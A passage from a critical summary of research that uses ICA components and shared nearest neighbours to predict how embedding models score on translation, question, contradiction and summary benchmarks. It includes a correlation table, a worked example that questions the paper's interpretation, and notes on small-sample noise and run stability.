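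In some models, one component has a much larger difference than the rest. The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all components differ equally and approaches 1 if a single component accounts for all the difference. They also counted how many of their ten nearest neighbours the two texts share, a measure that doesn't use components. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the models' benchmark scores when the models received no added instructions. Where the table gives a range, it covers several languages.

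| Task | Pairs | Peak in ICA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations (Tatoeba) | 5,000 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Science questions (ARCChallenge) | 937 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Web questions (WebFAQ) | 5,000 | −0.16 to 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Contradictions (RTE3) | 90 | 0.41 to 0.71 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 80 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The peak correlates well with translation scores, but shared neighbours predict scores at least as well as the peak does on every task except contradictions. Several of the models were built only for English, so they do badly at translation. Part of the high correlation may therefore just reflect the difference between English-only and multilingual models.

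To find out what the peak represents, the researchers shuffled the texts so that each one had a random partner. For English and Greek, the correlation with the benchmark scores fell from 0.90 to 0.22. They conclude that ICA mainly captures information about the correct pairs. A simpler possible explanation is that a model with a high peak gives translations similar values on everything except language. Suppose that one component is 1 for every English sentence and −1 for every Greek one, so the two sides always differ by 2. If translations differ by only 0.2 on each of the other 31 components, the Gini coefficient is 0.21. With random partners, the difference on the language component is still 2, but the differences on the others rise to about 1.1, and the coefficient falls to 0.02.

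The researchers labelled the peak components from the common words with the highest and lowest values. One end of one model's English–Finnish component had only English words, such as *quotations* and *perhaps*, and the other had only Finnish words. This division supports the label "language" better than the words' themes do. For science questions, one end had typical answers, such as *worm*, *needle* and *frog*, and the other had words such as *education*, *opinions* and *politics*.

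For summaries and contradictions, the words formed no clear category. These are the smallest data sets, with only 160 and 180 texts for 32 components. The ratio of dimensions to texts is about 0.2, more than 30 times the ratio for fastText, so some components could be patterns in noise. There may also be no single feature that separates an article from its summary, in which case a larger data set would not produce a clearer label.

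The researchers ran ICA eight times for each of four models on the translation task, where the peaks were strongest. Two of the models gave stable peak components in all ten languages, one in nine and one in seven. In one of the unstable cases, six runs agreed on one component and the other two on a different one.

The paper describes its analysis as correlational and suggests training models to preserve the structure it measured. If those models scored higher than otherwise identical ones, the structure would partly explain why some models do better.
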